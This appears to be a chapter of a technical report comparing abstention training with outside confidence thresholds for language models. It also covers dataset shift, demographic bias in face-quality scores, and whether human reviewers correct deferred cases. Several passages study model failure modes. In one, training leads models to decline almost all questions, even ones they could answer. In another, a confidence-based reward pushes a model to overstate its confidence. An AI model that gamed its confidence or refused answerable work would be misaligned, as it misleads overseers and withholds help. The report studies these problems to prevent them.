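Even when a score fits its model well, developers still need a way to decide whether the model should answer or hand over. One option is abstention training, in which they train the model to make this decision itself by replying "I don't know" or delegating, so each response is either an answer or a handover. The other is selective prediction, in which they train the model only to answer and use an outside score and threshold to decide when to hand over.

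The case for abstention training starts with the fact that ordinary training encourages guessing. If a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, a model never gains by declining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It applied this reward through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. On CRAG, a set of factual questions given here with retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 43.5% of all questions to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A version with no separate reward for declining got 60.3% right, but it almost never declined and got 39.5% wrong.

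The model trained to decline answered 76% of the questions, compared with about 92% before training, so part of the fall in wrong answers may come from answering fewer questions. Only a comparison at equal coverage, where both versions answer the same share of questions, can show whether the model also got better at choosing which ones to answer.

### The two designs at equal coverage

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They trained each model with TruthRL and recorded how many questions it answered. They then set a confidence threshold on the model as it was before that training, so that it answered the same number.

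The earlier formula for risk assumed that the answers stay the same. Training changes them, so the formula needs another term:

risk = (r − (1 − c) × p − g) / c

As before, r is the original error rate, c is coverage and p is the share of withheld cases that were originally wrong. The new term g is the share of all questions that training changed from wrong to right, minus the share it changed from right to wrong. In the opening example, withholding 200 of the 1,000 cases gave a risk of 3.75%. If training also corrects a net eight of the 30 remaining errors, risk falls to 2.75%.

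With TruthRL, p averaged 84.29%. With a threshold on the starting model, it was 59.47% using token probabilities, 74.84% using P(True) and 84.64% using semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. A strong outside score therefore picked out wrong answers as well as the trained model did. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering better, which lowered its risk by an average of 5.07 percentage points.

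If the main benefit of abstention training is better answers, developers can get it without teaching the model to decline. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models for accuracy alone, then applied a threshold to a probe's score. They compared this approach with TruthRL and two other kinds of abstention training. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples marked "sure" or "unsure", and UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the credit for declining during training. The table gives average risk, measured in each row at the coverage of the method named there.

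| Abstention training method | Its own risk | Starting model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 26.93% | 31.46% | 26.04% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

The accuracy-trained model's risk was 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. Both methods also did worse than the starting model, which had no extra training, when it was paired with a probe. The accuracy-trained model's risk averaged only 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for declining, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. All of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where it was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was 0.3 points better on average. The outside threshold thus matched the best abstention training on factual questions but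 did not clearly beat it.

As a side effect, accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama. A probe refitted to the retrained model remained almost as informative as before, so this design works best when developers refit the score after every round of training.

### How training can end in always declining

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward of 1 for success, c (here a reward, not coverage) for a safe fallback such as declining or handing over, and 0 for an error. By Chow's rule, the model should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above c.

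Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a reward of +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The model should then answer when its chance of being right, p, meets this condition:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The two rewards express the same rule on different scales. A c of 0.8 corresponds to a λ of 4, and both put the threshold at 0.8.

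A rational agent would follow this rule, but training changes a model in small steps and may lead it to a different one. Suppose λ is 4, and a model has a 95% chance of being correct on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.75 on an easy question and −2.5 on a hard one, so answering everything earns an average of −0.875. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, for an average of 0.375. However, the same internal signals affect the model's tendency to answer both kinds, so the large losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. The average reward rises from −0.875 towards 0, so training appears to be working, even as the model stops answering the easy questions.

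Recovery is slow because the model learns only from what it tries. If it answers with probability a, training pushes on its tendency to answer with a force proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 and about 0.001 when a is 0.001. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but Che and colleagues proved that this penalty's pull shrinks by the same factor.

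They then produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mix of trivia questions where answering every question loses points. On 500 questions that the model could nearly always answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

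Arora and colleagues had similar trouble in a maze where a small network could head for a goal or retreat to a safe square. Under a standard method, the network stopped retreating when c was 0.1 and always retreated when c was 0.3 or higher.

TruthRL did not collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may not meet one of the conditions for collapse, namely that answering every question loses points on average. The CRAG results with documents fit this explanation, since Llama started with more right answers than wrong ones. Without documents, it started with more wrong answers than right ones (44.5% against 40.1%), yet it still answered 55% of the questions after training. So collapse is possible but not certain when answering every question loses points on average.

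There are at least two repairs. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, keeps the fallback but replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) × ln(chance of success) + c × ln(1 − chance of error)

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds as much to the first term as raising it from 40% to 80%, so even a model that nearly always declines has a strong incentive to try.

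Che and colleagues instead stop training the model to decline questions, which amounts to adopting the outside threshold. Their model answers every question and has a small added output for its confidence, and they apply the threshold only once the model is in use. With this training, the share of answerable questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80% for the smaller model and reached 98% for the larger one.

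### Results in favour of training the model

GracefulRL provides the strongest evidence for the other side. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with five values of c from 0 to 0.8, each paired with an instruction in the prompt. The boldest instruction was to always attempt an answer, and the most cautious was to avoid guessing. On AIME problems, switching from the boldest to the most cautious cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

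At the most cautious setting, at least a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong, although a c of 0.8 is meant to allow an answer only when the chance of success is above 80%. The 8.9% error rate is lower because it is a share of all the problems, including those the model didn't answer. The boldest setting had 79.1% errors, so it solved at most 20.9% of the problems, and so the most cautious one solved at most 17.8%.

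GracefulRL also beat a threshold on stated confidence, with more successes at the same error rate. The competing model learned to state a confidence q with each answer and received this reward, where "correct" is 1 or 0:

correct − (correct − q)²

This made it a weak baseline. Its accuracy on AIME peaked early and then declined while its calibration kept improving. The reward formula helps explain why. If a model has a chance p of being right and reports it accurately, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Improving from 10% to 20% on a hard problem therefore adds only 0.03 to the average reward, compared with 0.10 under a reward for accuracy alone. Che and colleagues' analysis points to the same weakness, and they recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration.

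Minesweeper is a harder case for an outside threshold. The model reveals one cell of a grid per turn, so there is no single final answer whose confidence a threshold could check. An outside monitor could score each move, but after it blocked a risky move, the model would still have to find a safe one. Hitting a mine is an error, clearing the board within 12 turns is a success, and surviving without clearing it is a fallback. With a c of 0.5, GracefulRL won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, while a model trained only to win won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%.

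Yang and colleagues trained models to choose, before writing any answer, whether to solve a problem or delegate it. They ran the model on each problem five times to label whether it could solve it, then gave +1 for a choice that matched the label and −1 for one that did not. Delegating a problem the model could solve is therefore penalized as much as attempting one it could not, so a model cannot avoid penalties by always delegating.

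The choices were measured by macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two options so that a model can't score well by always choosing the more common one. On mathematics, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.80. Sample agreement, the best of the scores that need full answers, reached 0.78, and untrained scores based only on the question reached at most 0.57. The trained model needed only about 151 tokens to reach its choice. In a separate set of runs, it also beat a trained probe on the question, 0.85 to 0.71.

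Some of this information seems to be specific to the model. On programming problems, the model's choices correlated with its own success rate even after the researchers controlled for another model's (0.22 to 0.32). When they instead controlled for the model's own success rate, the choices correlated much more weakly with the other model's (0.04 to 0.09).

Training a model to decline can damage its ability to solve problems, and the extent of the damage depends on the training method. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models to output only the correct choice, the models kept on average 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. Models that learned to write a reason first kept 83% to 91%, and those trained with reinforcement learning kept essentially all of it. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained with R-Tuning on CRAG declined 91.3% of the school mathematics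 problems in GSM8K and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training.

### The missing comparison

The studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest, because they tested different conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested short factual questions and scored finished answers from a model trained for accuracy. Arora and colleagues tested long mathematical reasoning, and their comparison was a confidence-trained model that had lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested decisions made before the answer, when less information is available for an outside score.

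Yang and colleagues also counted a mathematics problem as solvable if any of the five attempts was right. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being counted as solvable, although a single answer would be wrong 80% of the time. A macro F1 of 0.80 therefore doesn't show the error rate among the answers that users receive.

None of these studies compared GracefulRL, at equal coverage, with a model that was trained for accuracy alone on the same mathematics problems and used a refitted probe or semantic entropy as its score. Arora and colleagues already trained an accuracy-only model to study how it guesses, so researchers would only need to add the scores.

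The AIME results indicate how good such a score would have to be. If the model always answers at its boldest setting and gets 20.9% right, a threshold would have to keep about 85% of the right answers and only 11% of the wrong ones to match the most cautious setting. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87 if the score ranks answers no better than chance among those kept and among those handed over. Ni and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.877 for Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on AIME 2024. Qwen3-8B is a different model, and an AUROC doesn't guarantee performance at a particular threshold, but the result suggests that an outside score could come close.

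A second test should cover decisions made before the model answers. It would compare how well Yang and colleagues' trained model, a more powerful probe and an assessor predict whether a single attempt will succeed. For tasks like Minesweeper, the outside system would have to judge every move.

### Changing the threshold later

An overseer may want to send more cases to review after a serious error, or fewer when reviewers are overloaded. With an outside threshold, the overseer can do either by changing one number. If the organisation has kept records of scores and graded answers, it can work out the coverage and risk at the new setting before applying it.

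A model trained with TruthRL offers much less control. When Zhang and colleagues retrained with the reward for declining set to −0.5, 0 and +0.5, coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings. In another test with one model, raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases had little consistent effect. Wei and colleagues got a wider range on CRAG, where the model declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions at rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, but each change still required a new training run.

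Adding an outside threshold to a model that decides for itself when to hand over can make it more cautious but not less, because a declined question has no answer to release. The missing answers also make auditing harder. To find out how many handovers were unnecessary, an overseer has to make the model answer those questions first. If the model answers every question and only the outside threshold decides when to hand over, those answers are already recorded.

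GracefulRL is more flexible, since changing a sentence in the prompt changes the model's level of caution without retraining. But the model learned only five levels, and the AIME results show that the overseer would have to measure the error rate at each one. Anyone who can edit the prompt can also change the level, so an organisation would have to control who edits it.

Yang and colleagues' method only decides whether to delegate each problem. When the trained Qwen3-4B handed over 73 of 490 mathematics problems to a much larger model, overall accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. Handing over the same number at random gave 72%, and the larger model alone got 86%. An overseer who wanted to hand over 150 problems would need a ranking of the 417 that the model kept. The probability that the model assigns to "delegate" might provide that ranking, and the overseer would then be setting an outside threshold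 on a trained model's decision.

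## Do the scores hold for new data, other groups of people and updated models?

An overseer who changes a threshold uses past scores and graded answers to predict the effect. These records come from a particular mix of cases and one version of the model. Sceptics argue that a reliability score can be trusted only to the extent that today's cases resemble the data the score was based on. Researchers call a mismatch between the two dataset shift.

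When the data, the group of people or the model changes, the scores may no longer rank wrong answers lowest. Even if they still do, the old threshold may be wrong, because the same score may now correspond to a higher error rate.

### Faces from surveillance cameras

A program that predicts how good a face picture looks to people can work almost perfectly on one new dataset and poorly on the next. In *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 5,004 pictures from three models of surveillance camera, taken in offices, outdoors on a campus, and of people in vehicles on roads. About 25 people rated each picture. The researchers trained two programs on one set of pictures and tested them on another. GFIQA-20K and CGFIQA-40K are older sets of face pictures from the internet. The table gives the rank correlation between the programs' scores and the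 human ratings.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | DSL-FIQA | SFIQA-Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFIQA-20K | CGFIQA-40K | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| CGFIQA-40K | GFIQA-20K | 0.949 | 0.935 |
| GFIQA-20K | Surveillance | 0.551 | 0.589 |
| CGFIQA-40K | Surveillance | 0.563 | 0.603 |
| Surveillance | Surveillance | 0.941 | 0.938 |

Both programs do well on surveillance pictures after training on such pictures, so the ratings are not unusually hard to predict. A developer who tested only on the second internet set would not have expected the drop. The cameras' software may partly explain it. In poor conditions the software automatically enhances faces, which can add false detail, and the raters' overall scores depended heavily on whether a face looked authentic. Pictures from the internet probably contain fewer such faults.

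These correlations measure agreement with people, so they don't show how many matching failures a score would miss. Yang (2025) reports in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* that the algorithms in NIST's border-photo test do worse on kiosk pictures than on arrival pictures. The second image in each pair is also poorer in the kiosk test, so some of the extra failures may come from that image, which the score doesn't describe.

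### Language models on unfamiliar tasks

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They rescaled the area under each score's curve so that 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets with short answers and three with long ones.

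| Training data for the probe | Hidden-state probe, short answers | Attention-based probe, short answers | Hidden-state probe, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, some on the same task | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset on the same task | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets on a different task | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One dataset on a different task | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

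Sequence probability, which needs no training, scored 0.57 on the short answers, and both probes beat it only on the dataset they had trained on. On the long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance (−0.01), so neither it nor the probes would be much use for long answers of an unfamiliar kind. The two probes tied on familiar data, so a test on that data alone could not have shown which would do better on new data.

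Part of the drop depends on how the researchers graded the answers. When a language model graded them, the hidden-state probe trained on several datasets from a different task scored 0.48 instead of 0.35. Simple probes trained on the new data worked reasonably well, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness.

Changing the programming language has a similar effect. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's programs are correct, both in the language the probes were trained on and in another. In the new language, the average AUROC fell from 0.886 to 0.779 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 0.851 to 0.704 for GPT-OSS-20B. The trained methods' AUROC there was only about 0.05 higher than that of the model's own confidence for Qwen3-Coder, and no higher for GPT-OSS. The Qwen3-Coder probe had mostly learned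 to recognise hard problems. Its AUROC for telling a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem was only 0.553, even in the training language.

Smaller changes weaken the scores less. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes on an artificial task in which a model must track which entity has which obligation. When the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed, the probes beat the models' own confidence for all six models without being refitted. Each test changed one feature and left the type of mistake the same, which may explain why the probes still worked.

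Calibration can fail in the same way. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that probes and assessors improved calibration on familiar questions but did not consistently do so on code and factual questions from outside their training data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a calibration method that did well on familiar data but did worse than raw token probabilities when the mathematics dataset changed. Another version of the method had a calibration error of 0.08 when the language changed, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Finlay and colleagues tested models trained to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On two unfamiliar benchmarks, these models had a lower calibration error than the best models trained to give a single estimate.

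To find such weaknesses before deployment, developers should hold back whole sources of data, such as one office or one type of document, instead of a random sample of cases. They should also compare the trained score with sequence probability on the held-back cases. If the trained score does no better, the simpler score is the safer choice for new material.

### When hard cases become more common

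A threshold can let through too many errors when the mix of cases changes, even if the score works as well as before on each kind of case. Suppose an organisation allows an error rate of up to 4% on the answers it uses without review. Its threshold accepts the answers to 75% of easy cases and 50% of hard cases. Of these accepted answers, 1% are wrong for easy cases and 10% for hard cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases as the share of hard cases rises from 20% to 60%.

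| | 20% hard cases | 60% hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases accepted | 600, with 6 errors | 300, with 3 errors |
| Hard cases accepted | 100, with 10 errors | 300, with 30 errors |
| All cases accepted | 700, with 16 errors | 600, with 33 errors |
| Error rate | 2.3% | 5.5% |

With 16 errors in 700 answers, the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate is below 4%, so the organisation had good reason to choose this threshold. But the bound applies only to the original mix of cases.

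*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) shows that thresholds can fail when the mix of questions changes. The researchers used equal shares of easy, medium and hard science exam questions to set thresholds that would limit the error rate to 10%, then raised the share of hard questions to half. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of random trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. Even with the same mix, this was more than the intended 5% of trials. The researchers attribute that excess to the small calibration set, but they also searched 100 thresholds without correcting for the search.

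They had classed questions as hard by the model's own uncertainty, which the threshold also uses. When they used another model's uncertainty instead, the limit was still exceeded in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the problem doesn't depend on that choice. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions cut these failures to 2% or less. However, a stricter method meant to keep every group within the limit at once reduced Qwen's coverage from 84.9% to 47.8%, even with no shift in the data.

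A shift towards easier cases wastes reviewers' time instead. When Salem and colleagues used a threshold set on a harder exam, Llama answered 28.8% of the science questions, compared with 69.5% using a threshold set on those questions. With the harder exam's threshold, Qwen and a third model, Gemma-3-4B, answered none.

In the example above, reviewers would receive 400 cases per 1,000 instead of 300. An increase in cases sent to review is a warning that requires no extra grading, but it appears only if the score marks the new cases as doubtful. Grading a random sample of the accepted answers is more reliable. In a sample of 300, about 7 answers would be wrong before the change and 16 or 17 after it.

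### Differences between groups of people

Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, applied OFIQ, the open-source implementation of the ISO/IEC face standard, to four datasets and compared scores by age, gender and skin tone (on a ten-step scale). The overall quality score showed no noticeable difference between skin tones, but two of the separate measures, average brightness and dynamic range (the spread between dark and light areas), were lower for people with darker skin. No measure differed clearly by age or gender.

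Halfen and colleagues speculated that measures of a specific property, such as illumination, would have fewer hidden demographic biases than overall scores. These results suggest the opposite, although such a measure at least shows engineers what to correct.

The study compared distributions of scores and did not test whether the differences matched real recognition errors. NIST's analysis of the same software, in *Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability* (Busch, Doersch and colleagues, 2024), found small differences in the overall score too. It grouped high-quality application photos by sex and six regions of birth. Overall scores were slightly low for West Africans of both sexes and for East African women. The underexposure measure was high for both African regions, and the overexposure measure was high for East Europeans and East Asians. The two studies don't directly contradict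 each other, because region of birth is not the same as skin tone.

A small difference in scores between groups can lead to a large difference in their rejection rates. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly from 40 to 100 and another's from 34 to 94, and a system rejects every picture that scores below 46. It rejects 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, although their average scores differ by six points. If 2% of the pictures in each group would fail to match, and all of these score below 46, the system needlessly rejects 80 of every 1,000 pictures from the first group and 180 of every 1,000 from the second.

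Busch and colleagues show that a fairness index based on average scores can miss this. In an artificial example, three groups had average scores of about 72, 84 and 90. An index of how unequal the averages were gave 0.93, where 1 is perfectly fair, but an index of the gap in discard rates, averaged over all thresholds, gave 0.3. They suggest reporting, for each group at each threshold, how often the system discards a usable picture and how often it keeps one that later fails to match.

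They also describe a bias against people who wear glasses. OFIQ's measure of face occlusion counts transparent glasses as covering up to about 15% of the face. In their test, these glasses did not significantly affect match scores, so a strict occlusion limit would reject usable pictures. Older people may be affected more often because they may be more likely to wear glasses.

Sometimes a low score is accurate because the equipment produced a bad picture. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of poor lighting for people with dark skin and a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people, both of which raise the rate of missed matches. Lowering the quality threshold for these groups would only let more bad pictures through. Comparing scores by camera and group would help to find such problems, and better lighting or an adjustable camera would fix them.

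Error rates on the cases that remain after deferral can also differ between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined this on five datasets of images and text. As models withheld more of their least confident predictions, average accuracy rose on every dataset, but accuracy for the worst-performing group usually rose less than for the others or not at all. When models judged whether one sentence follows from another, halving the share of cases they answered raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. When they identified hair colour, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell.

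Keeping only a model's confident predictions lowers accuracy when its errors are more confident than its correct predictions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 cases right in one group, and is highly confident in 30 of the correct predictions and 30 of the 40 errors. Keeping only those 60 predictions lowers its accuracy from 60% to 50%. Misleading patterns in the training data can cause confident errors. Jones and colleagues give the example of fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model may learn to rely on the tube and confidently miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

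In tests, training the model to have similar accuracy in every group largely solved the problem, and withholding predictions then helped every group. This training requires group labels, which developers don't always have.

Later work has examined whose predictions are withheld. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that predictions are often most uncertain for under-represented groups, so withholding uncertain predictions can add to existing disparities. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) measured deferral rates for software that predicts whether pupils will answer questions correctly. With 20% of predictions deferred overall, rates for gender groups ranged from 19% to 22%. By school year, they ranged from 15% to 18% for younger pupils and from 22% to 29% for older ones. The researchers do not consider this unfair, because no group had more deferrals than the difficulty of its cases would explain.

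Equal review rates and equal error rates can therefore conflict. If one group's cases are harder, bringing its error rate down to that of other groups will usually require reviewing a larger share of them. An organisation should measure both rates for each group, which requires grading enough accepted cases from every group, including small ones.

### Updated models

An update can improve a model but make its old score less effective at identifying errors. In the opening example, the 200 lowest-scoring cases out of 1,000 contained 70 of the 100 errors, and risk was 3.75%. Suppose an update halves the errors to 50, mostly by correcting cases that already had low scores, so that the lowest 200 now contain only 20 errors. The other 800 still contain 30, so risk is still 3.75%. Reviewers now find an error in one of every ten cases they check, down from about one in three.

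A quality score trained on the failures of face matchers from 2014 might reject pictures that today's matchers handle easily. Grother gives the example of two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two matchers from 2014 failed to match them, while matchers from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match. But scores may not go out of date quickly, since Biometric Update found older algorithms near the top of NIST's test.

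For a language model, a new prompt can have the same effect as an update. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt and then switched to one that asked for reasoning. The error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Resetting the threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. More formal wording barely changed the error rate, and their method remained reliable when they stored the model's weights at lower precision. An organisation can't tell in advance which changes will matter, so it should test the threshold after every change to the model, prompt or settings.

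The cost of refitting depends on the error limit. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, an organisation needs at least n accepted answers with no errors, where

(1 − 0.10)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives 29 answers, or 149 for a limit of 2%, and any error among them raises the number needed. When Salem and colleagues set a new threshold for Llama with a 10% limit, 25 graded questions were too few to accept any answers. Coverage was 55.9% with 100 questions and 70.4% with 500, so a few hundred were enough to set the threshold.

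Retraining the score itself takes more data, because it requires examples of failure. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, collecting 50 errors at random means grading about 2,500 answers. An organisation can put off retraining and reset only the threshold while the old score still ranks the new model's errors well. It can check the ranking by running the new version on a fixed set of questions with known answers and recomputing the AUROC. Repeating this test weekly or monthly would also help detect changes that a supplier makes without notice.

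### Deliberate distortion

Most travellers want a face matcher to recognise them, but someone trying to avoid recognition benefits from a poor picture. A quality score can't distinguish deliberate faults from accidental ones. If the system discards the picture and does nothing else, that person avoids recognition. NIST suggests responding to low scores with a new picture or a fingerprint check, either of which removes much of the benefit. To find gaps in the procedure, an organisation can have its own staff present poor samples and count how many staff get through unidentified. It can also look for people whose pictures repeatedly score low at cameras that work well for everyone else.

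Training can unintentionally distort the confidence that language models state. *Confidence Before Answering* reports severe overconfidence both in models trained to follow instructions and in models trained only for accuracy. One small model got 13.8% of mathematics questions right with a calibration error of 0.77, which implies that its stated confidence averaged about 90%.

The distortion could be worse if the training reward depends on the model's stated confidence. Suppose a system releases only answers with a stated confidence above 90%, and training gives one point for each correct answer released and nothing otherwise. The model then earns the most points by always stating more than 90%, because a withheld answer never earns a point. Penalizing released wrong answers would reduce this incentive. The same risk applies to a probe if developers use its output as a reward.

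After each round of training, developers can detect such distortion by comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on questions kept out of training. They should also compare stated confidence with a score that was not used in the reward, such as agreement between repeated answers. If stated confidence rises but accuracy and agreement do not, they should apply the threshold to a different score.

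## Does human review correct the cases it is sent?

A good reliability score finds the cases that a model is likely to get wrong, but human reviewers may get them wrong too. If a blurred picture contains too little detail for a face matcher, it may also contain too little for an examiner. The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Biometric sample quality* (2024) leaves this question open, listing "utility of biometric samples or references for human examiners" as outside its scope. A low quality score is therefore a better reason to take a new picture than to ask a person to judge the old one.

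### The break-even error rate

In the opening example, the model gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and 70 of those errors are among the 200 cases that go to review. The model is wrong on 35% of the reviewed cases, so review reduces errors only if the reviewers get fewer than 35% of them wrong.

| Reviewers' error rate | Errors in the 200 reviewed cases | Errors in the other 800 | Error rate over all 1,000 |
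|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 3% |
| 25% | 50 | 30 | 8% |
| 35% | 70 | 30 | 10% |
| 40% | 80 | 30 | 11% |

When reviewers have a 25% error rate, it takes ten reviews to remove one error. At 40%, the 200 reviews leave ten more errors than there would have been without review. Risk is 3.75% in every row because it is measured only on the cases the model handles alone, so the risk–coverage curve is the same however accurate the reviewers are.

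Reviewers can correct the model's wrong answers, but they can also change its right answers to wrong ones. Suppose the model gets 70 of 200 reviewed cases wrong and reviewers correct 60% of those, removing 42 errors. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers introduce fewer than 42 new ones, or about 32% of the 130 right answers.

### Comparing the model with the person

Chow's rule sends a case to a reviewer when the model's chance of being right falls below a fixed threshold. This works if reviewers are about equally accurate on every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, which also takes into account how accurate the reviewer is likely to be on each case. Their example is a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

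Let p be the model's chance of being right on a case, h the person's chance on the same case, and d the cost of a review when an error costs 1. Using the model's answer has an expected cost of 1 − p, and handing over has an expected cost of 1 − h + d. The system should hand over when

p < h − d

If h is the same for every case, the right-hand side is constant and the rule is Chow's. The threshold is then the 0.85 calculated earlier if reviewers are right 95% of the time and the review cost is 0.1. If h varies between cases, the threshold varies with it.

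Suppose a clinic has 100 cases of each of two conditions and compares a fixed threshold of 0.8 with the rule above, again with a review cost of 0.1.

| | Condition A | Condition B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of being right | 60% | 85% | |
| Doctor's chance of being right | 50% | 98% | |
| No review | 40 errors | 15 errors | 55 |
| Fixed threshold | doctor decides, 50 errors | model decides, 15 errors | 65 |
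| Comparison of model and doctor | model decides, 40 errors | doctor decides, 2 errors | 42 |

Both methods send 100 cases to the doctor, but the fixed threshold sends the wrong 100 and does worse than no review. This would still happen if its scores were perfectly calibrated.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a classifier to make this comparison. They add one output, "defer", to the possible labels. Each training case needs the true label and the person's own answer. The outputs are shares that add up to 1, and the penalty for a case is

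−ln(share for the true label) − ln(share for "defer")

where the second term applies only if the person was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the share for each label approaches that label's probability divided by 1 + h, and the share for "defer" approaches h / (1 + h). If the likeliest label has a probability of 0.6 and the person is right 80% of the time, the shares are 0.33 and 0.44, so the system defers.

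Estimating p and h separately also allows the comparison, without retraining the model. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this can waste the model's capacity. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only draw a straight line between classes. A line fitted to everyone doesn't separate the classes well in either group. Training the model together with the router lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. But an organisation that buys access to a finished model can't retrain it this way, so it has to use separate estimates.

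Estimating h is harder than estimating p because a model can answer thousands of test questions overnight, far more than a doctor could. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes. Real decisions were hard to obtain, so they simulated the decision-makers in their experiments. Simulated people don't change their behaviour when they learn that a model has sent them a case, as real reviewers might.

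### What people do when a model defers

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether real people correct the cases a model sends them. The task was to say whether a picture from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. On the data used to set up the router, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The router sent about 1% of the pictures to people, and the model was right on only 57.7% of those.

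In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 of the pictures the model had handed over, selected so that the model was right on exactly half. With each picture, participants saw either a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither. When they saw neither, they were right 58.4% of the time, far below the volunteers' accuracy on ordinary pictures. The note alone raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because participants expected a difficult picture and looked harder.

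Showing participants the model's prediction did harm overall. When the model was wrong about a picture, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 50.6% in the other conditions. When the model was right, seeing its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. Participants followed the model more when they were unsure of their own judgement.

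People and the model also tended to fail on the same pictures. When participants couldn't see the prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Reviewers with these rates would correct about 35 of the 70 errors in the opening example and make about 44 of the 130 right answers wrong. Their error rate would be about 39%, above the break-even point. The participants were not specialists, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the messages to have the same effects on other tasks or on experts.

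In a later experiment with specialists, the deferral message had a less welcome effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to decide how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, using written case records and X-rays. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, so each case required three decisions.

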